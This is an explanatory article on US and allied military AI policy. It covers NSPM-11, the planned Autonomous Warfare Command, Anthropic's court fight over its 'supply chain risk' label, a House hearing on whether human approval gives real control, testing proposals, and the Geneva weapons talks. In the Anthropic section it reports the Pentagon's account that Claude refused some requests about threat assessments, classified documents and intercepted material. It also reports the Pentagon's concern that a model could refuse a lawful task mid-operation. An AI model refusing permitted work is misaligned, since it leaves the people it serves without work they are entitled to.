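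President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, ordering Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. Military Times still cited the 2023 version when it covered a congressional hearing two weeks later, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new one by early December.

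A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what would protect them if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Trump's order does not propose either change. It calls for rigorous testing and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which it does not specify.

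The Pentagon applies its existing guidance on AI unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed one official from each of ten Pentagon AI projects, out of more than 300. KJZZ reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, which is how a force would notice distribution shift, a change from the conditions the system was trained on. The division that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a nonbinding 2021 memo.

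### Better decisions, speed, cost and rivals

In NSPM-11, Trump appealed to better decisions, writing that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" when the military adopts it appropriately. He gave no error rates and did not mention stress or fatigue. A precise attack can still hit the wrong building, as happened in Minab.

Hegseth has mainly stressed pace and cost. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would supply drones and robots to the whole military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." His complaint that the Pentagon adopts equipment too slowly may well be right, but it doesn't show that people take too long to approve a shot.

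*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning that cheap weapons should force an enemy to spend more than the weapons cost. A cheap drone can have a human pilot, so cost alone is no reason to remove the pilot. Autonomy saves money on staff when one person can run many drones, but that person then has less time for each decision. If an operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes an attack every ten minutes, the operator has 30 seconds per proposal.

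The command does not exist yet. Its planners aim to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command under existing law, but that the Senate would have to confirm the commander and some of the planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress. The planners wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires would still apply.

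British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times. The reported argument is about rivals, with one official saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor reports no decision, but adds that other NATO countries were discussing similar changes. Trump made much the same point about rivals in NSPM-11, accusing competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

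The argument from speed can hold even if machines make worse decisions than people. If one side's drones react in two seconds and the other side's need ten seconds for approval, the slower side may lose a drone fight even if its people identify every target correctly. But the argument doesn't justify rushing a planned strike on a building. It also sets no limit on acceptable errors, and every country can use it by pointing to the others.

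Jamming is a different reason for removing people from the decision. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator. The operator then cannot approve the attack, however quickly they decide, so the options are to let the drone continue or lose the attack. The danger depends on how much can change after the link breaks. A drone that attacks a tank the operator saw five seconds earlier carries much less risk than one that searches a village for half an hour.

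### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed the terms on which the military could use the company's language model, Claude. According to Anthropic's court petition, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes it, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

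Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of the capability objection, arguing that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to use in fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He accepted that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions, and said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

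His claim gets some support from the tests in which small changes of wording altered a model's advice on nuclear strikes. But no model in those tests had to pick targets for a drone, and the public accounts of the dispute contain no error rate for Claude, or for people, on that task.

The Pentagon's answer was mostly about who should set the limits on Claude's use. Hegseth wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", which would leave the limits to the law and the chain of command. The department also argued that it could not depend on a model that might refuse a lawful task. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a PJ Media opinion piece that favours the Pentagon, reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. NSPM-11 later ordered agencies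 to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" AI that troops depend on.

Both sides therefore argued about reliability, but they feared different failures. Anthropic feared that a model would attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared that it would refuse a legitimate job in the middle of an operation. One model could easily have both faults, so evidence about one does not settle concerns about the other.

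The legal case has gone back and forth:

- **4 March 2026:** Hegseth designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The label, which officials have usually applied to foreign adversaries, stops contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.
- **August:** Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, strikes down one of the two designations.
- **25 September:** A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one.
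- **13 October:** Anthropic asks the court to rehear the case.
- **18 November:** The administration urges the full court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The court does not seem to have ruled on the request yet, so the ban on Pentagon work remains in effect. The September ruling still allows the rest of the federal government to use Claude.

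The two courts applied different laws, so they disagreed less than their results suggest. The law in Lin's case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The law in the Washington case is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Neither court decided whether Claude could choose targets safely.

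Each side also had something to gain from its position. Anthropic markets itself partly on safety, and it would suffer badly if people blamed Claude for a massacre. But its refusal put a $200 million contract at risk. The Pentagon benefits if other suppliers see what happens to a company that insists on conditions, although it also has a duty to make sure its equipment works. These interests are a reason to look for independent tests, but they don't show that either argument is wrong.

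Anthropic's reason for its limit also applies to uses that the limit does not seem to have covered, such as Claude's work in Maven, which included ranking targets for people to approve. A model that is too unreliable to fire on its own can still put a wrong target at the top of a list. Anthropic could reply that a person can catch the mistake, but only if that person has time to check.

The ban doesn't authorise any autonomous weapon either. If the Pentagon builds one around another company's model, Directive 3000.09 still requires testing and, in most cases, approval from senior officials.

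### A hearing about the approval button

On 16 September witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that requiring a person's approval may provide little control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation and step in before it caused harm. She also said that AI in Ukraine had cut the time taken for some decisions from hours to minutes.

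The commission opened with a story that seems to favour human judgment. In Kirkuk in 2004, the US Army squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding.

Like Petrov's decision, this is a single remembered success. It is still a good example of abduction, because Ellison found an explanation that fitted both the gunfire and the frightened face. But he could see the face because he was standing in the street. An officer approving strikes from a list on a screen would have known only about the gun, the car and perhaps a label. The story therefore supports having a person at the scene more than having one approve strikes remotely.

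Approval records can't show whether the person is really in control. If officers approve 99 of 100 recommendations, the software may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking. A military could tell the difference by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many the officers reject. Mysyshyn proposes related tests, run under realistic time pressure, that also cover bias, civilian protection, whether operators can interrupt the system, and whether investigators can trace a decision.

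Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that systems based on statistical inference can give very different outputs after small changes in their inputs, and that people may be unable to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation. He asked policymakers to consider how a system fails in its particular setting as well as how autonomous it is.

The US military lacks the records that would show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI contributed to an incident, which the law does not now specifically require. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. He added that AI can help verify intelligence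 and spot changes in images.

The Pentagon's inspector general found in May that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior committee had stopped meeting.

### Testing machines or limiting their use

In 2019 Mary Cummings proposed replacing the demand for "meaningful human control" with meaningful human certification. She argues in Technology and Society that a pilot pressing a button in a hurry has little meaningful control, so the human decision that matters comes earlier. In the first layer of her scheme, people certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. In the second, rigorous tests must have shown that the weapon identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement significantly better than people "in similar circumstances".

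Cummings thought that machine-learning systems could not pass at the time, and that engineers did not yet know how to test them properly. She believed armed forces would have an obligation to use any system that did pass. She also wanted to end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

Her test would supply the measurement that the comparison objection says is missing, provided that the people in it are as tired and hurried as they would be in combat. It would also need many cases. Suppose people make an error at a rate *p*, and the machine makes none in *n* independent trials. To be 95% confident that the machine's error rate is below *p*, the testers need

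(1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05

If people err 10% of the time, 29 trials without an error are enough to show that a machine errs less often. If people err once in 1,000 trials, it takes about 3,000. Showing that a new system beats Patriot's 2003 record of one wrong engagement per 20,500 sorties would take about 61,000 sorties without a mistake. A machine that does make errors needs a larger test. To distinguish an error rate of 8% from a human rate of 10%, testers would need roughly 3,200 cases each for the machine and for people, by the usual statistical standards.

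The result would also hold only for conditions like those in the test, so limits on use help. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The hypothetical machine that erred mostly in unfamiliar cases would do much better if a rule confined it to the open sea, where such cases are rarer than in a city.

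The table applies the proposals and the current American rule to three imaginary weapons.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Cummings | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles | Testing, but no senior review | Already accepts such systems because people react too slowly | Restrict its use |
| A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Testing and senior approval | Allow it if it clearly outperforms people | Restrict its use, or ban it if it is unpredictable |
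| A drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself | Testing and senior approval | Allow it if it clearly outperforms people | Ban it |

Each proposal needs different evidence. Cummings's proposal needs error rates for people and machines on the same cases. To apply a ban on unpredictable weapons, governments would need repeated tests showing how much a weapon's behaviour varies and whether its users can foresee what it will hit. To set limits on use, they would need to know how often civilians or friendly forces enter the area where the weapon operates.

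Better testing can't settle the disagreement in the last row. The Red Cross holds that people must keep control over decisions to use force, which is close to the moral objection that a machine should not kill even if it is more accurate. A drone that spared more civilians than human soldiers do would pass Cummings's test and still fall under the Red Cross ban.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss these limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its seventh review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of the year, but the conference did not even agree to start negotiating one.

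It instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Anews reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted in October for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

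Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The number of states that support negotiating an instrument may differ from this total, because a state can support negotiations without wanting the instrument to be binding soon.

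The experts also have to agree on what they are regulating. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. If the experts define it as a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, the rules will leave out software that chooses targets for a hurried officer to approve. Since the convention works by consensus, any member could block a binding agreement again in 2028.
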